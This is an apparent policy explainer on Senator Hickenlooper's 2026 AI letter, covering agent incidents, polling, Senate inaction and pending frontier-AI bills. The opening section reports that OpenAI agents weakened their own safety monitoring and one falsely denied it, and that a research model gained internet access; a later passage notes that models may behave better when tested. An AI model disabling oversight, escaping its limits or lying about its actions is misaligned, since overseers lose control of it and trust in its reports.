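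In August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Speaker Mike Johnson to have AI executives testify about hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, 2026, "House Democrats Urge AI CEOs To Testify On Hacks"). Senators of both parties separately demanded information from OpenAI about a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, 2026, "Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup"). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, October 2026, "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...").

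Two later cases are more worrying than their immediate effects suggest. In the first, ABC News reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it (October 2026, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring"). OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. In the second case, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, November 2026, "Managing frontier AI risk").

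These cases don't show whether risk is rising or falling. OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and a company that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it. Calculating a rate of misbehaviour would also require knowing how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, and agents did far more work in 2026 than in earlier years. None of the incidents came close to killing thousands of people or shutting down a power grid.

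These incidents do show that agents can get into systems they are not supposed to enter, and that the people affected may not hear about it for months. Before 2026, one could reasonably say that such behaviour happened only in artificial tests, but it has now happened outside them. A catastrophe would require much more, because an agent or its user would have to do great damage before anyone could stop it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that a capable model does not automatically have the power to cause a disaster, because banks, hospitals and governments have their own defences. The Medicare breach is some evidence that those defences are patchy, though the minor effects suggest that they offer some protection.

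Hickenlooper reports the experts' warning accurately, and it is reasonable to think the risk is rising, but nobody has measured it. Experts estimate a low chance of catastrophe in any single year, though 1.5 percent is still far too high for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

### Inequality, war, blackouts and terrorism

The other dangers Hickenlooper names are forecasts. The biological study gives some support to his fear of terrorism, since easier access to expert help could matter to an attacker. Breaches by AI agents make an attack on a power grid easier to imagine, but no agent is known to have caused a blackout. AI could concentrate wealth if the owners of a few companies take most of the gains, or spread it if cheap expertise helps everyone else. The payroll data doesn't show which will happen, although it does show that young workers' chances of a job have so far suffered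 more than their base pay. His warning about war is too general to test.

### Do Americans want Washington to lead on AI?

Hickok and Rotenberg reported that 56 percent of voters in NBC News' exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That is a high share for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but the question combines two issues. A voter who feared losing control of superintelligent machines and a voter who disliked a noisy data centre nearby could give the same answer. The poll also does not show which way the issue influenced their votes, or whether they wanted Congress to act.

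Voters were clearer about data centres. In the same poll, 76 percent opposed a new one in their community. Voters also backed restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures, but such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results overstate national opposition. They are also evidence that people are turning to their town or county for help rather than to Washington.

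The Pew Research Center asks more generally whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Hickok and Rotenberg cite a rise in the share who are more concerned, from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, when only 9 percent were more excited. But Pew had already found 52 percent in 2023. Most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release, and the national figure has hardly moved since. Among adults aged 18 to 34, however, the share rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. This fits what Hickenlooper wrote about young people, whatever is causing their trouble finding work.

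In an AP-NORC poll (October 2026, "Most adults think AI is developing too fast"), 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, November 2026, "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI"). "Somewhat concerned" includes many people who rarely think about the subject, so the 73 percent is a better measure of how widespread the worry is than of how strong it is.

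None of these questions was about who should lead, but an older Pew survey covered government regulation of AI. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 58 percent of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. But 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively.

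Hickenlooper is right that most Americans are uneasy about AI and want more regulation. He goes beyond the polls when he says they are "desperately looking to Washington" for leadership, because many people who want rules doubt that Washington can write good ones.

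## Has the Senate been slow to act on AI?

The Senate has been much quicker to study AI and draft bills than to pass them. Senators have talked about AI a great deal since 2023, but few laws have resulted. When Hickenlooper wrote his letter, Congress had still not required companies to test frontier models before releasing them or to report serious accidents. Committees had approved many AI bills, though, some unanimously, and the full Senate had passed a few.

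### Schumer's first attempt, 2023–24

Democrats held the Senate majority in 2023 and 2024, and Republicans held the House. Schumer, then majority leader, started early. By April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he was showing experts a framework for regulation, according to Axios' *Schumer lays groundwork for Congress to regulate AI*. The framework would have made companies disclose who trained an algorithm and for whom, where its data came from and how it arrived at its answers. It also called, vaguely, for "transparent and strong ethical boundaries".

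Schumer then began educating his colleagues about AI. The first of three senators-only briefings took place on 13 June, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). In the autumn, he and Senators Martin Heinrich (Democrat), Mike Rounds (Republican) and Todd Young (Republican) hosted nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" on subjects including elections, copyright and national security. More than 150 experts took part.

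Committees held ordinary public hearings in the same period. At the best known of these, in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. That September, KUNC's *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress* (2023) reported that Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a new AI regulator. A Senate bill to create one would have been unlikely to pass the House.

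The four senators, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" of suggestions to committees, not a bill. It called for federal spending on non-military AI to reach "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. Jalonick (2024) reported the $32 billion as a three-year total, which would be about a third as much per year. The senators were less definite about regulation, asking committees to look for gaps in existing law and, "if necessary", to place "case-by-case requirements" on high-risk uses of AI.

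Some committees acted quickly on AI. At the end of July 2024, the Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved a batch of AI bills on the same day. They included Hickenlooper's VET AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, an earlier version of the bill he reintroduced in 2026. The Senate had just unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, published by Senate Democrats, Schumer counted "at least five" AI bills that had moved in two weeks. He also regretted that opponents had blocked two bills on AI deepfakes in elections from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

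None of these bills became law that year. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that supporters tried to add several AI measures to legislation that Congress had to pass, but a few Republicans would not agree. One was Ted Cruz of Texas, who saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

### A deepfake law and a fight over the states, 2025

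Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee. He was willing to regulate some uses of AI, and had written the Take It Down Act with Klobuchar. The act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It shows that the Senate can pass an AI bill, but the act puts no duties on companies that build frontier models.

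The next big Senate vote on AI was about whether to stop states from regulating it. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version that would have spared some state laws, but their deal collapsed during the final night of voting.

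Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) identified the one opponent as Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. Cruz therefore voted for removal too. The vote overstates how many senators had wanted the states to stay free to regulate, because some gave up on the moratorium only when it had no chance of passing.

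### More warnings and no agreement, 2026

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act for a second time in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. The first version had died in the House. In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which covers age checks for chatbots, but leaders had not scheduled a floor vote by early May, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026). The Commerce Committee also unanimously approved a bill to give parents more control over children's use of chatbots, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

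Legislating on frontier models proved much harder. In early September, Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were drafting a bill on catastrophic risks. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that her sources thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

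Others pressed the Senate to act while the three negotiated. On 14 September, Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tested frontier models and planned to defend against AI cyberattacks. He did not announce a bill of his own (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). Two days later, 20 organisations wrote to Thune and Schumer to ask for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (ARI, 2026).

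On 29 September the negotiators admitted that they were stuck. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up the bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a different bill, which would create an AI Safety Board with the power to set binding standards. Any senator can refuse consent, and Cruz did. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He had some reason to complain of haste, because Warner's bill did not yet have a number. His complaint about secrecy was weaker, since as of 10 September his own draft had gone to AI companies and advocacy groups but not to the public.

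By mid-November, the pending bill with the most momentum was the energy bill Hickenlooper supported, which does not address what AI models can do.

The table shows how far some AI measures got. It leaves out bills that went no further than introduction, because one senator can introduce a bill alone.

| Stage | 2023–24, Democratic majority | 2025–26, Republican majority |
|---|---|---|
| Senators studied AI | Three briefings, nine forums, one roadmap, public hearings | Public hearings |
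| A committee approved a bill | VET AI Act, Future of AI Innovation Act, Klobuchar's election bills | GUARD Act, CHATBOT Act |
| The Senate passed a bill | DEFIANCE Act | Take It Down Act, DEFIANCE Act again |
| A measure became law | AI provisions in yearly defence bills | Take It Down Act, AI provisions in a defence bill |

### Why bills stalled

The four senators' roadmap says that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". This is true, and it makes a broad AI law harder to write. But it does little to explain why the bills in the table stalled, because they had already got through the Commerce, Judiciary and Rules committees.

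Lack of expertise is also a doubtful explanation. Merve Hickok, who leads an AI policy group, told a House committee in March 2023 that the country lacked "the expertise in government" to manage AI. She was speaking about government in general, but Congress did close its own technology advice office in 1995. If lack of expertise were the main problem, senators would probably have struggled to produce bills at all, and they have produced plenty. More technical staff might still have helped them settle harder questions, such as what a safety test should measure.

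The 60-vote threshold for ending debate is a bigger obstacle. Schumer's majority held 51 seats in 2023–24, so he needed at least nine Republican votes to reach it. But senators rarely tested whether an AI bill had 60 votes. A leader can overcome a single senator's objection by spending days of floor time on a bill. Schumer did this in July 2024 for a children's online safety bill, which passed the Senate 91 to 3 and then died in the House. He did not do it for the AI bills that committees approved the day after that Senate vote.

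Disagreement over preemption, where federal law overrides state law, explains more of the delay since 2025. Many people who want federal safety rules disagree about whether states should be able to add stricter ones. The 20 organisations that wrote in September wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Cruz wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft Cruz was negotiating would have overridden state AI laws, though that doesn't prove that preemption stalled it.

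A House proposal shows how hard it is to compromise on AI regulation. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a group of House Democrats rejected it the same day. Unions and civil liberties groups also opposed it. Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, supported preempting state laws but not this bill.

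Senators also disagree about who should enforce the rules. Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".

The evidence on industry lobbying is mixed. The 2025 moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), but only one senator voted to keep it. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) wrote to Schumer that technology companies tend to lose public votes, but that their power "behind closed doors is immense" and good bills often die without a vote, including under his leadership. This is plausible, since preventing a vote is easier than winning one, but it is hard to test because outsiders can't easily tell whether a bill died from lobbying or from lack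 of agreement. By September 2026, OpenAI was publicly asking Congress for national safety rules, though companies can support regulation in general and still resist the strictest version.

### Did the closed forums cause the delay?

Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame Schumer. In June 2023, before the forums began, they asked him to open future meetings and release the material from his briefings. They argue that he instead gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could not assess what the executives said. They point out that the 9/11 Commission, to which Rotenberg had testified, held public hearings even on national security.

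Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, were harsher, calling the forums a "stalling tactic" (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). The four senators had said they wanted an "unvarnished" discussion in which experts could challenge one another. They published a list of attendees with links to their written statements, so the public got a partial record.

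Schumer gave a different account of why legislation failed. On 10 December 2024, he told the Senate that he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to try to finish AI legislation that year (Congressional Record, 2024). After the November elections, he said, Senate Republicans "chose to walk away". He thanked Rounds and Young, and blamed "a handful" of their colleagues.

Schumer's account fits the end of 2024, when Republicans were about to take the majority and could expect better terms if they waited. It doesn't explain the previous 18 months, and Cruz was already objecting to the bills before the election.

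Hickok and Rotenberg argue that public hearings would have helped people understand the proposals and the need to act. That may be true, but committees debated the main bills in public, and an open forum seems unlikely to have changed Cruz's view of them. Their criticism is stronger as a point about accountability. The forums probably did more harm by taking up time than by being closed. Schumer's framework was circulating in April 2023 and the roadmap appeared in May 2024, so the process took 13 months of a two-year Congress and left the committees to do most of the legislating in an election year.

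### The case for going slowly

A federal AI law passed in 2023 might have regulated the wrong things. Schumer's first framework was mostly about where algorithms came from and how they reached their answers. By 2026 senators were worrying about AI agents that broke into computer systems, a problem the framework barely touched. Colorado, Hickenlooper's own state, passed a broad law on AI discrimination in May 2024, and its legislators postponed it the next year, before it had taken effect. Mistakes in a federal law could last longer, because it would be as hard to get 60 Senate votes to fix the law as to pass it.

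Regulation also has drawbacks. The American Spectator's *Chuck Schumer Is Dead Wrong on AI* (2024) argued that pricing software helps families find better deals, and quoted Johnson as wanting to "resist overregulating" because innovation mattered. Cruz adds that the United States is in an economic and ideological race with China.

Existing law covers many harms from AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI, and an employer that discriminates breaks civil rights law even if software picked the candidates. The roadmap says such laws should apply to AI, but warns that it can be hard to tell whether an opaque system complies.

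States and the executive branch did not wait for Congress to act. States had nearly 100 AI laws in force by July 2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposed, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Trump administration has its own framework for testing models before release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

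These are good arguments against a detailed law in 2023, but much weaker ones against a basic law in 2026. A duty to report serious accidents would have been useful however AI developed, and the reports would have shown senators which other rules they needed. Existing law mostly punishes harm after it happens, which is little help with a catastrophe. A president can also undo a predecessor's orders, as Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office. Schumer complained that the new testing framework was not public, so outsiders could not judge how well it worked.

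### How quickly the states moved

California's legislature passed its first safety bill for frontier models in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, about 20 months after the first bill was introduced. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

New York was faster. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's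 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53. But comparing the Senate with the three states is a little unfair to the Senate. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three, and none normally needs 60 percent of a chamber to end debate. Senate Democrats have needed Republican votes throughout, and since 2025 they have also faced a president who opposes most regulation of AI.

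State laws also make the federal delay less harmful. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so the state's SB 53 already applies to much of the American frontier AI industry. But states are poorly placed to test models against classified threats or negotiate with China, and Congress could still override their laws.

### What "too slowly" can fairly mean

Hickenlooper's charge is fair if he means that senators have missed their own targets. Schumer wanted AI legislation in 2024 and did not get it. Two years later, Gold's sources thought the Cruz–Klobuchar bill might be ready by mid-September, but the two senators still had no agreement at the end of that month. Caution alone may not explain the delay, since Warner said in September that he had "not talked to a single member on either side of the aisle" who thought Congress could stand still.

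The charge is unfair if Hickenlooper means that senators ignored AI or that the Senate alone is to blame. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act twice, and the first time the bill died in the House. It is harder to judge whether the Senate has been too slow given the danger, because that depends on how large the danger is and whether the proposed bills would have reduced it.

Hickenlooper's own VET AI Act is an example of the problem. It cleared the Commerce Committee in July 2024, under a Democratic chair and with Schumer in charge of the floor, but had not become law when Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer in November 2026. After clearing the committee, the bill still needed floor time and Republican votes.

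## What AI rules does the letter want ready on the first day?

Other members of Congress have drafted rules for most of the policies in Hickenlooper's letter, some in the two weeks after he wrote it. Their drafts show what his phrases could mean in law, though he endorses none of them in the letter.

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next majority leader's day-one plan could largely consist of deciding which bills to revive first.

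### Three bills on frontier models

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the main AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December. Two are House bills, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. All three bills would have a Commerce Department regulator run a testing system for advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

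| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Main demand on developers | Independent verification, but no binding federal safety standards | Meet the government's safety standards | Get a licence before releasing a model |
| Who enforces | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
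| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Republican sponsor | None at present | Celeste Maloy | None |

Trahan's bill has changed a good deal since the summer. She and Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That version would have overridden some state laws, though fewer than their June draft would have. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because it displaced so much state law.

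Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The bill had three Republican sponsors in July and now formally has none, possibly because it dropped preemption.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November, the day Hickenlooper sent his letter, and a full draft on 2 December. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, one of the Republicans who also dislike preemption, says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

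Companies object that a floor leaves them with many sets of rules. So far the state laws are fairly similar. California, New York and Illinois have all built theirs around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The objection will get stronger if more states pass laws and the requirements start to conflict.

### Who tests a model, and who pays the tester?

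Hickenlooper's VET AI Act would address an early part of this problem by requiring the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidelines for companies' internal checks on their AI systems and for outside evaluations. After NIST published them, an advisory committee of up to 20 members would recommend qualifications and accreditation rules for evaluators, according to PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*.

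No company would have to hire an evaluator or follow the guidelines. The bill's Republican co-sponsor, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, presents this as an advantage, praising a "voluntary set of guidelines" in her office's *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*.

The Commerce Committee approved the bill in 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced it on 31 July 2025, and Elissa Slotkin and Todd Young joined as sponsors in February 2026. As of June, the bill had got no further than its referral to the Commerce Committee, according to WTFVote's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*. Hickenlooper will probably find it easier to get a vote there under a Democratic chair.

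The three bills in the table need something like the voluntary bill, even though it looks weak beside them. If the law requires an independent check, someone has to decide what counts as a check and who is competent to do one. Otherwise a company could meet the requirement by hiring a friendly consultant to ask a chatbot a few questions.

The SAFE AI Act assigns the testing to the government. Federal evaluators can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and they don't rely on the company they are testing for future business. But the government needs enough skilled evaluators to keep up, and the companies pay very well for the same people. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), in a close reading of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, raises the issue of capacity at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would do much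 of this work. Private organisations could expand faster, but they would depend on the industry for income.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft from Anthropic under which evaluators register with the Commerce Department and AI companies may pay them, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would stop a company from paying only for a good report, but an evaluator could still go easy on a client it hopes to keep. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own products and could take their business elsewhere. The regulator could instead assign the evaluators and charge the companies for them.

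Access matters as much as money. An evaluator who can only use the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, learns little about what the model could do if someone got around them. A serious test would need access to a version without safeguards, records of how the company trained it, and models that only employees use. It would also need rules about what evaluators can publish. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, used Anthropic's internal data for a report on the pace of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publication could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable worry, but the redactions left outside readers unable to check much of METR's reasoning.

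A test can find a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that none exists, and a capable model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A company could misleadingly cite a pass as proof that its model is safe. Even so, outside testers catch some failures that a company has missed or would rather not discuss, and a failed test gives the government specific grounds to act.

The White House may get frontier developers to hire external safety auditors before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given the companies until 31 December to do so. If they comply, the remaining questions for Congress will be who picks the auditors, what they can see, and whether a later president can drop the requirement.

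### Cyber and biological risks

To "mitigate" these risks, a law would have to require developers to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and to control who can use those abilities. A developer might test the model on dangerous tasks before release, add filters that block dangerous requests, watch for customers who keep trying, and check the identity of anyone who wants access to sensitive functions. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any monitoring.

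Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, a bipartisan group of senators, proposed this kind of oversight in a bill on 19 December 2024. *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024) would have created an office in the Commerce Department with the power to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill had no chance of passing because that Congress ended about two weeks later. The newer bills address many of the same issues.

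A hard question remains about how dangerous a model must be before the government can block it. Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold, requiring a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a narrow power, since the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models in June. But a vague power would also be dangerous, because an administration could use it against companies it disliked. The main problem is the word "imminent". Someone who used a model to design a pathogen might need months to produce it, so a regulator could struggle to show on the day of release that the danger was imminent. A threshold based on the severity and likelihood of harm would fit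 biological risk better.

Many useful AI abilities are also dangerous. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal exploit it, and much of the biology needed to make a weapon is also needed to make a vaccine. Banning these abilities would take them away from defenders too. Anthropic tried a compromise in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, by giving it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A law could require a similar head start for defenders, but the government would have to make sure that it included small hospitals and town water systems as well as large technology companies.

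### Reports, penalties and lawsuits

Trahan's July bill shows some of what Hickenlooper's "clear rules of the road" could include. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026), every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, and tell an under secretary of commerce about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

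According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, and some incidents would count even if they hurt nobody. The reasoning is the same as in aviation, where regulators collect reports of near misses because they reveal the same faults as collisions. Hickenlooper had used aircraft as a model for AI regulation, and near-miss reporting may be the part of that comparison that applies best to AI.

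News of the Medicare breach took about three months to reach the Australian government. A 72-hour reporting rule would have sped this up, but OpenAI would have had to report to the US government, so Australians would still have depended on American officials to pass the news on.

A company that broke the July bill's reporting rules could have faced a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. State attorneys general who opted in could have enforced the penalty alongside the federal attorney general, which matters because a federal administration friendly to the industry might choose not to enforce it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* found that the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, even though employees may be the only people who know when a company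 hides an incident.

The SAFE AI Act goes further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a software fault, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server to do it. The stranger could sue the developer for negligence today, but would have to show that the developer had been careless, which is difficult when even the developer can't explain what the agent did. Depending on the final wording, the new liability could remove that requirement.

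A liability rule could lead developers to hold back useful agents, and small companies might not be able to afford insurance. But without one, the person whose system an agent entered often pays for the damage, despite having no say in how the developer built the agent. The developer is in a much better position to prevent the damage.

Liability is much less effective at preventing catastrophes. A company that caused an epidemic would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, so it has too little financial reason to prevent one. A law that relied on lawsuits alone would therefore not adequately address the danger Hickenlooper treats as the gravest.

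### Competition and open models

An "open" AI model is usually one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. A small company can then build a product without paying OpenAI or Google for every use, and a hospital can use the model while keeping patients' records on its own computers. Outside researchers can also study the model in ways that a company's website doesn't allow.

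The same openness defeats several of the controls in the previous sections. If the government orders a company to withdraw a model, the company can switch it off on its own servers, but nobody can switch off copies on thousands of private machines. A user can also retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards, usually for far less than it cost to build, and the developer will never see what the user does next. If that user causes harm, a court would have to decide how much to blame the original developer.

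One response is to test a model before its developer publishes the weights, and to allow publication unless the model has any of a few specified dangerous abilities. Most open models would pass, but the best ones might not. Open developers would then stay permanently behind a handful of large companies, adding to the concentration of wealth and power that Hickenlooper also warns about. Still, it seems reasonable to require more evidence before publishing weights, which is irreversible, than before releasing a model that the developer can withdraw. However, an American rule would not stop Chinese companies from publishing models that Americans could download.

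Regulation can also hurt competition more directly, because a large company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. Trahan's July bill addressed this by limiting independent verification to "very large" frontier developers. That protects start-ups, but size is an imperfect guide to danger, because a small company could take someone else's powerful open model and make it much more dangerous for a modest sum.

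Cybersecurity Dive described a House bill that would help open-source programmers without requiring any company to publish a model. It would make AI companies give these programmers access to advanced models that can find and fix vulnerabilities, and it would have the Government Accountability Office audit how well companies protect model weights. Openness fits badly with the rest of Hickenlooper's list, so he was probably right to use the verb "examine."

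### Should Congress ban recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement worries people mainly because of its speed. If each generation of AI built the next in less and less time, developers would have less time to test each model before it produced its successor, and a fault in one generation could pass to all later ones.

AI is already speeding up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed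 from current models.

OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents working unaided completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

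This is not yet recursive self-improvement in the full sense. Agents that fail at more than half of such tasks can't run a laboratory, and people still decide what to work on. METR's estimate is also for well-specified tasks, which suit AI best. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a senator who wants to restrict self-improvement before it happens doesn't have much time.

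In November, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). He and Sanders had introduced a much broader bill in September. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human intelligence or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. The agency would enforce the ban, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison or, if they are companies, lose their right to exist.

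Senator John Hickenlooper suggests banning a way of building AI systems, which is narrower than the Sanders–Casar bill's ban on a kind of system. The text his office published includes the word "autonomously", which leaves room for AI research that people still direct. Reason's headline points to the risk of drafting a ban too broadly. OpenAI has already reported agents that weakened its safety monitoring, so a ban on systems that subvert human control might cover models that companies sell now.

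A narrower ban is still very hard to write, because ordinary coding help and self-improvement involve the same work. A programmer at an AI company might ask a model to fix one line of code, to run a hundred experiments overnight and report the best result, or to improve the next model and come back in a month. Most people would see the first request as ordinary help and the last as something close to self-improvement, but there is no obvious line between them.

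Congress could forbid AI from writing any code that a company uses to train AI. That rule would be clear, but it would outlaw everyday practice at every leading developer. It would also cover agents that look for ways to make models safer, and perhaps an outside programmer who used AI to improve a free software library that an AI company later adopted.

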